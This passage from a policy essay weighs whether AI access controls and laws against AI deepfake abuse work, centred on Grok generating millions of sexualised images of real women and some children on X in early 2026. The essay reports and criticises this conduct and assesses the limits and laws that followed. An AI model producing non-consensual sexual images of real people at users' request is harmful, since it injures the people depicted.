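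Supporters of tighter access draw the opposite conclusion from the same advances. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, calls on governments to treat the growth of these abilities as a national security risk that needs urgent action. Anthropic, which has already accepted the disadvantages of restricting its own models, wants strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models. Such rules would answer the objection that a careful company just loses customers to a careless one. They would also strengthen the position of the few companies able to comply, including Anthropic.

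Access controls are most justified where resilience is slow or weak. A software maker can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but vaccines against a new virus take much longer, so limiting a model's most dangerous biological help to vetted researchers makes sense for the same reasons as DNA screening. For hacking, access controls and resilience depend on each other, because organisations need the time that controls give them to install fixes, but that time doesn't help those that never install them.

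Applying tighter rules to open models is harder, because the only reliable control is to stop developers from publishing the weights. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September 2026 that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. An American ban could bind American developers, but not Chinese ones such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu. It could stop American companies from offering the Chinese models openly, but people who had already downloaded them would still have their copies, and criminals would have the least reason to delete theirs.

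The inevitability argument cannot yet be judged for controls on access to AI models, because nobody has measured misuse against a baseline, and the models, their users and the controls all changed within a few months. The evidence on hosted models is more encouraging than the rise in attacks suggests. Filters stop most attempts in tests, and the restrictions on the Mythos models kept their hacking abilities from the general public for five to seven months. The argument looks much stronger for abilities that open models already have, because filters on hosted models can't withhold those abilities and Moonshot's cuts removed only a small part of them.

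## Do laws against particular AI abuses work?

The inevitability argument should be at its strongest for fake sexual images of real people, because open models can already make them. "Nudification" tools turn an ordinary photo, usually of a woman, into a realistic fake of her naked. The models behind these tools are public and cheap to run on a home computer, and the victim may never find out.

Lawmakers have responded by prohibiting particular abuses, as the FCC did with cloned voices in phone calls. They can act at several points. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, split image abuse into four steps: finding a capable tool, getting a photo of the target, making the image, and posting it. Each step takes some effort, and many people evidently don't manage all of them. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* sampled 1,000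 opening posts from a board for adult requests on the anonymous forum 4chan, and 86% were requests for a fake sexual image of a real person, often a girlfriend, co-worker or classmate. Fewer people would need to ask if free models had made everyone able to produce these images themselves.

### Whom each law reaches

| Law | Status in December 2026 | User | Maker of the tool | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
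| EU ban on nudification | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Professional users | Yes | Only if it offers such a tool |
| US Take It Down Act | Crimes since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 | People who publish images | No | Must remove images within 48 hours of a request |
| Offences in England and Wales | Sharing since January 2024, making since early 2026 | People who make or share images | Not directly | Separate duties under the Online Safety Act |
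| Minnesota ban | On hold since 2 October 2026 | No | Yes, with large fines | Only if it offers such a tool |

The EU ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

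Despite its name, the EU ban on nudification apps prohibits an abuse. It bans tools built for nudification, but a general image generator can stay on sale if its maker takes reasonable steps to prevent that use, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explained. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these steps. The AI Act doesn't govern purely personal use, so punishing someone who makes nudified images at home falls to national criminal law.

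The American act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image without consent, whether the image is real or fake. Platforms must also remove copies, and victims can complain to the FTC if a platform doesn't act within 48 hours. The act places no duties on the company that made the tool used to create a fake image.

The offences in England and Wales are the strictest on individuals, because making a fake is a crime even if nobody else sees it. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, oversees the platforms. In September it warned technology firms that they had weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

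### Grok before and after the limits

The largest recorded outbreak of this abuse happened on X, Elon Musk's social network. Users there can reply to a post and ask Musk's chatbot, Grok, to alter its picture. Grok posts the result publicly, which reduces the four steps to one.

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok produced fourteen times as many images on X as it had over the previous nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of those images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated about 3 million, including 23,000 of children, a figure based on 101 images in a sample of 20,000. Fortune (2026) reported a separate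 count of one day's images that found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which is roughly consistent with the lower estimate.

Nudification tools had been available for years before this, but abuse rose sharply when using one became free, instant and public. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who want such images will make them no matter what anyone does.

Governments reacted within days. France opened an investigation on 2 January. Ofcom opened another on 12 January, while Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. X restricted image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers around 9 January. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

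| Period | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | Images Grok posted on X | 311,762 |
| 31 December–8 January | Images Grok posted on X | More than 4.4 million |
| 25 December–1 January | Share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing | 53% |
| 13–14 January | Share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing | Below 10% |
| 19 February–27 March | Share of image conversations in which a user asked for a sexual image of a real person and got it | About 3% |

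The two figures on minimal clothing come from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European research group AI Forensics. They are the best evidence that the limits worked, since they measure the same thing two weeks apart. The drop came before X announced its stricter rule, so most of it was probably due to the subscription requirement or to filters that X hadn't announced. AI Forensics fairly complained that X was charging for the capability instead of removing it, but a fee deters casual users, and card payments make the remaining users easier to identify.

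Comparing the 3% from Fontana and colleagues with the 53% from AI Forensics would exaggerate the improvement. AI Forensics counted anyone in scanty clothing, whatever the user had asked for, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, and they have no figures from before the limits. The 3% is also a share, so it can't be converted into a number of images without knowing how many Grok made in those weeks. X had refused to give Fontana and colleagues data, so they sampled Grok's public replies through their own accounts.

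Those who carried on after the limits look like the determined minority that the inevitability argument predicts. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases from 839 users. Of those users, 170 accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine accounted for a fifth. This is partly encouraging, because a company can watch or close nine accounts. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd*, an analysis of posts from 7 January, also found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse, and it found at least partial location data for 20 of the worst repeat offenders.

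The limits applied only to Grok's account on X. Grok's app and website kept making sexual images in private, and AI Forensics found that nearly all of the 2,000 conversations it analysed contained nudity or sexual activity. Some of the abuse on X may have moved there, but nobody outside the company can count it, and the EU's main law on platforms did not cover Grok's app at the time. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still on X on 15 January.

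None of the laws in the first table contributed much to the fall. The EU ban did not exist yet, and the American removal duty was four months away. X acted in response to public disgust and investigations under more general laws. It could act quickly because Grok is a hosted model.

### One site closes and others grow

MrDeepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, depicting 3,800 people. It closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and said that a critical service provider had permanently cut it off. Traffic to that site alone would suggest complete success, but it would not show whether viewers went elsewhere.

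*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient* tracked three other sites until the end of September 2025. It used activity in each site's ordinary pornography sections to estimate how many posts the deepfake sections would otherwise have received. One forum received about 737 more posts a week than estimated, and 4chan's request board received about 3,300 more. On the third site, the section for AI images received about 100 more a week, while two related sections showed no significant change.

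The study attributes the rise to activity moving from one site to another, but that can't be the whole explanation. MrDeepfakes received about 49,000 posts in its lifetime, an average of roughly 130 a week over seven years. Even if every contributor had moved to the first forum and posted at the same rate, they would explain less than a fifth of its gain. Posting on the first forum had also begun to climb in March, before the House voted. Image tools were improving throughout 2025, so ordinary pornography is a poor guide to how fast deepfakes would have grown anyway. Most likely, demand was rising and the closure did little to slow it, which is still discouraging for anyone who hoped the closure or the new law would deter people.

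It does not cover the removal duty, which began in May 2026. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit that could be used to test that duty. In 2024 researchers reported images on X through its process for non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them in three weeks. When they reported images as copyright violations, X removed them promptly. X could evidently act fast when it had a strong enough legal reason. Repeating the audit now would show whether the 48-hour limit gives X a strong enough reason to act on reports of non-consensual nudity.

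Other companies in the chain could also refuse their services. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the firms that help people find these tools, including search engines, app stores and the advertising platforms that send them a lot of traffic. Cutting off payments worked against sellers of counterfeit software but looks less promising here. Civitai, a site for sharing image models that people had long used to make deepfakes, turned to cryptocurrency after a mainstream payment company dropped it. Others, such as people on 4chan, make these images for free, so there are no payments to cut off.

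### Lawful images, wrongful removals and private use

Opponents of the Take It Down Act worry that platforms will delete too much. Platforms risk a penalty if they leave up an illegal image but are protected if they remove a lawful one in good faith, so their safest course is to remove whatever anyone reports. Someone could exploit this to take down a news photo or a rival's lawful work. Supporters can answer that platforms can restore a wrongly deleted image but can't recall a fake that has spread for a week. That answer is weaker for news, which loses its value quickly. An audit that also reported some harmless images would show how often platforms wrongly delete them.

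The argument over lawful speech has reached the courts in Minnesota, where the legislature passed a ban on nudification tools in May 2026 with one vote against. Grok's maker, xAI, sued in July. It argued that the law could cover shirtless men and harmless swimwear pictures, and that a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, according to TechSpot. Mike Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, thinks the apps are bad and the law "ridiculously overbroad". The state replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* that it was banning sexual images, which include a "staggering" amount of child abuse material.

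On 4 September a federal judge let Minnesota enforce the law while the case continued, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The ruling did not settle whether the law violates free speech. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that an appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October.

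Even so, the law had already had an effect. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared the fines, and Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed in the state before the September ruling. Comparing Minnesota with neighbouring states over those weeks would be a rare clean test of whether a law aimed at a tool's maker works.

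xAI does have a point about definitions, and no wording avoids the problem entirely. The EU text is narrower, since it refers to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities. It is therefore less likely to catch a beach photo, but it may also miss a woman whom somebody has put in a bikini without her consent, which was the typical abuse on X in January. In Fontana and colleagues' later sample, 54% of cases involved a change into a sexualised outfit, and 42% involved removing clothes or adding nudity. The European Commission is consulting on guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), and much will depend on where they draw this line.

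The hardest objection concerns images that never reach a platform. If someone makes them at home with an open-weight model and shows nobody, the English offence applies in theory, but the police have no way of knowing unless they search his computer for some other reason. I see no full answer to this.

Much of the harm comes from other people seeing the image, though, and platforms and prosecutors can act at that point. Users of hosted tools are also easier to catch than they may expect. According to Masnick, police have arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them.

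### How to tell whether the EU ban works

The EU ban had applied for three days by 5 December, so nobody can judge it yet. Fines and closures will make news first, but they measure enforcement. Better evidence would come from four kinds of data:

- Visits from EU countries to all known nudification tools together, compared with visits from similar countries that have no such ban. VPN use would blur this.
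- Test requests to the main image generators, sent in the same form before and after the ban, to see how many they refuse.
- A repeat of Fontana and colleagues' sampling of Grok, ideally with X's cooperation.
- Surveys that ask pupils and adults the same questions every year about whether anyone has made such images of them. Only surveys would pick up images from every source, though they still miss victims who never find out.

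Complaints to the police or to hotlines are a less useful measure, because a well-publicised law encourages people to report. Since 2 December, a second rule has required generators that were already on the EU market before August to mark their output as AI-made in machine-readable form. So if fewer fakes circulate next year, the reason may be that platforms have become better at spotting them.

### A provisional verdict

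It is too early to judge whether the inevitability argument holds for the laws themselves. The EU ban is recent, and the American removal duty has yet to be measured against the very poor 2024 baseline. The forum data support the argument, but they cover a site closure and a law that nobody was yet enforcing against platforms.

The inevitability argument held in part for Grok on X. Sexualised images fell sharply from a measured baseline within days of the limits, but some paying users kept making them, and others could switch to Grok's own app, which remained open. The limits also stopped lawful users without a subscription from making images on X. No country has banned image generators, so there is no ban to compare. Malaysia and Indonesia came closest by blocking Grok, but all other tools remained available.
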